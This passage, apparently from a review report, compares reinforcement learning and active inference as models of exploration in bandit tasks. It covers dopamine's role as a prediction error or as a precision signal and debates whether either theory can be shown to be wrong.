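- *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026) found that in bandits with drifting payoffs, people seem to compare their current option with a threshold instead of comparing all the options. This held even when comparing options would have paid better.
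- *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* (2026) derived a formula for the value of information from a trained network. It predicted the choices of 89 people in a bandit task better than a UCB rule.
- *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours* used Thompson sampling with a bonus for new options and some purely random choices, a combination that had predicted held-out choices best in earlier work.

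Active inference has yet to face any of these models.

### Two accounts of dopamine

Both theories also make claims about dopamine, a chemical that some brain cells use to send signals. In RL, short bursts of dopamine carry the reward prediction error, which is the reward an animal gets plus the reward it now expects, minus the reward it expected before. In active inference, dopamine signals precision, which here means how confident the animal is that its plans will lead to what it prefers.

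The classic evidence comes from recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys, which Poschl summarises. The neurons first respond to unexpected juice. Once a cue reliably predicts the juice, they respond to the cue instead, and if the juice then fails to arrive, they fall silent at the moment it was due. Suppose the juice is worth 1:

| Moment | Reward prediction error | Confidence in plans | Neurons |
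|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | +1 | rises | burst |
| Cue that predicts juice | +1 | rises | burst |
| Expected juice | 0 | unchanged | no burst |
| Expected juice missing | −1 | falls | pause |

Both accounts fit this pattern, but they differ over what dopamine does. In reinforcement learning, it signals a prediction error, which changes what the animal learns and so affects its later choices. In active inference, it signals precision, which determines how closely the animal follows the scores it already has, and so should immediately affect how random its choices are.

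There is evidence for both effects. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived, imitating a prediction error. The rats learned about a cue that they would normally have ignored. RL predicts this, while the precision account needs an extra assumption about how confidence affects learning. In support of the precision account, the brain-imaging study mentioned at the start of this report linked the variability of people's choices to dopamine receptors in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. This result doesn't rule out RL, which also has a parameter for variability, the inverse temperature.

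RL theorists also give dopamine a second role, in which its slowly changing background level follows the average rate of reward and sets how vigorously an animal acts. Active inference theorists have proposed that dopamine adjusts the weight of prediction errors in perception. As each side adds roles, the accounts become harder to tell apart. Drug studies complicate the comparison further. In *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* (2025), methamphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, changed how people adapted their learning rates, and the effect depended on how well they had performed without it.

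Information offers a cleaner test because it can have value without bringing any reward. Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka reported in 2009 that monkeys strongly preferred to see a cue showing whether their next drink would be large or small, although seeing it didn't change the drink. The dopamine neurons that responded when monkeys expected more water also responded when they expected information. A reward-maximising RL agent would not prefer the cue. Neither would an active inference agent that counts information correctly, because the monkey learns the drink's size moments later anyway, so the total information is the same with or without the cue. Without modification, only the active inference formula for fixed plans predicts the preference, because it counts the cue's information twice. RL modellers can reproduce the preference by treating early information as a reward.

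### Can either theory be wrong?

Critics often say that the free energy principle is impossible to refute. Maxwell Ramstead, who works on the principle, reports in his abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) that detractors consider it overhyped and think it offers "post hoc explanations of data". The usual reply is that the principle is like a piece of mathematics, and that researchers should test the specific models they build with it.

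The principle alone does not predict what a person will choose, because it doesn't specify the person's preferences or generative model. Zhang and colleagues cite the complete class theorem, which holds that for any behaviour and reward function, there is some set of prior beliefs that makes the behaviour ideal. They count this as a strength because it lets researchers describe each person by the beliefs that would explain their choices, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

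Suppose a slot-machine player alternates between machines A and B, whatever they pay. An active inference modeller can explain this perfectly by giving the player a strong preference for observing a change of machine, and an RL modeller can do just as well by adding a reward for switching. Suitable preferences or rewards can also explain a player who chooses A at random on 70% of pulls, or in any other proportion of pulls. A free choice of reward function makes RL as flexible as active inference, and the hypothesis that all goals amount to maximising reward is no easier to refute than the free energy principle.

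Specific models do fail, however. The Rescorla–Wagner rule with a fixed learning rate can't explain why people learn faster in volatile conditions. The active inference model without forgetting fitted the two-step task badly. Poschl fitted three active inference models to simulated choices from two Q-learning agents, and none fitted them well. The models' structure and most of their parameters were fixed in advance, so they couldn't imitate every pattern of choices.

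A researcher can make free preferences testable by estimating them in one condition and keeping them fixed in another. For example, they could fit a player's preferences while the machines' payouts are stable, then use them to predict the player's choices after the payouts swap. A player who really prefers alternating between the machines should continue to do so after the swap, while a player who was responding to the payouts should change their pattern of choices.

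Such tests work only if the fitted parameters describe something lasting about the person. In Smith and colleagues' three-option task, parameters fitted to the same people a year apart agreed only modestly, with intra-class correlations between 0.25 and 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the difference may be real change, since many participants were recovering from addiction, but some may be measurement error.
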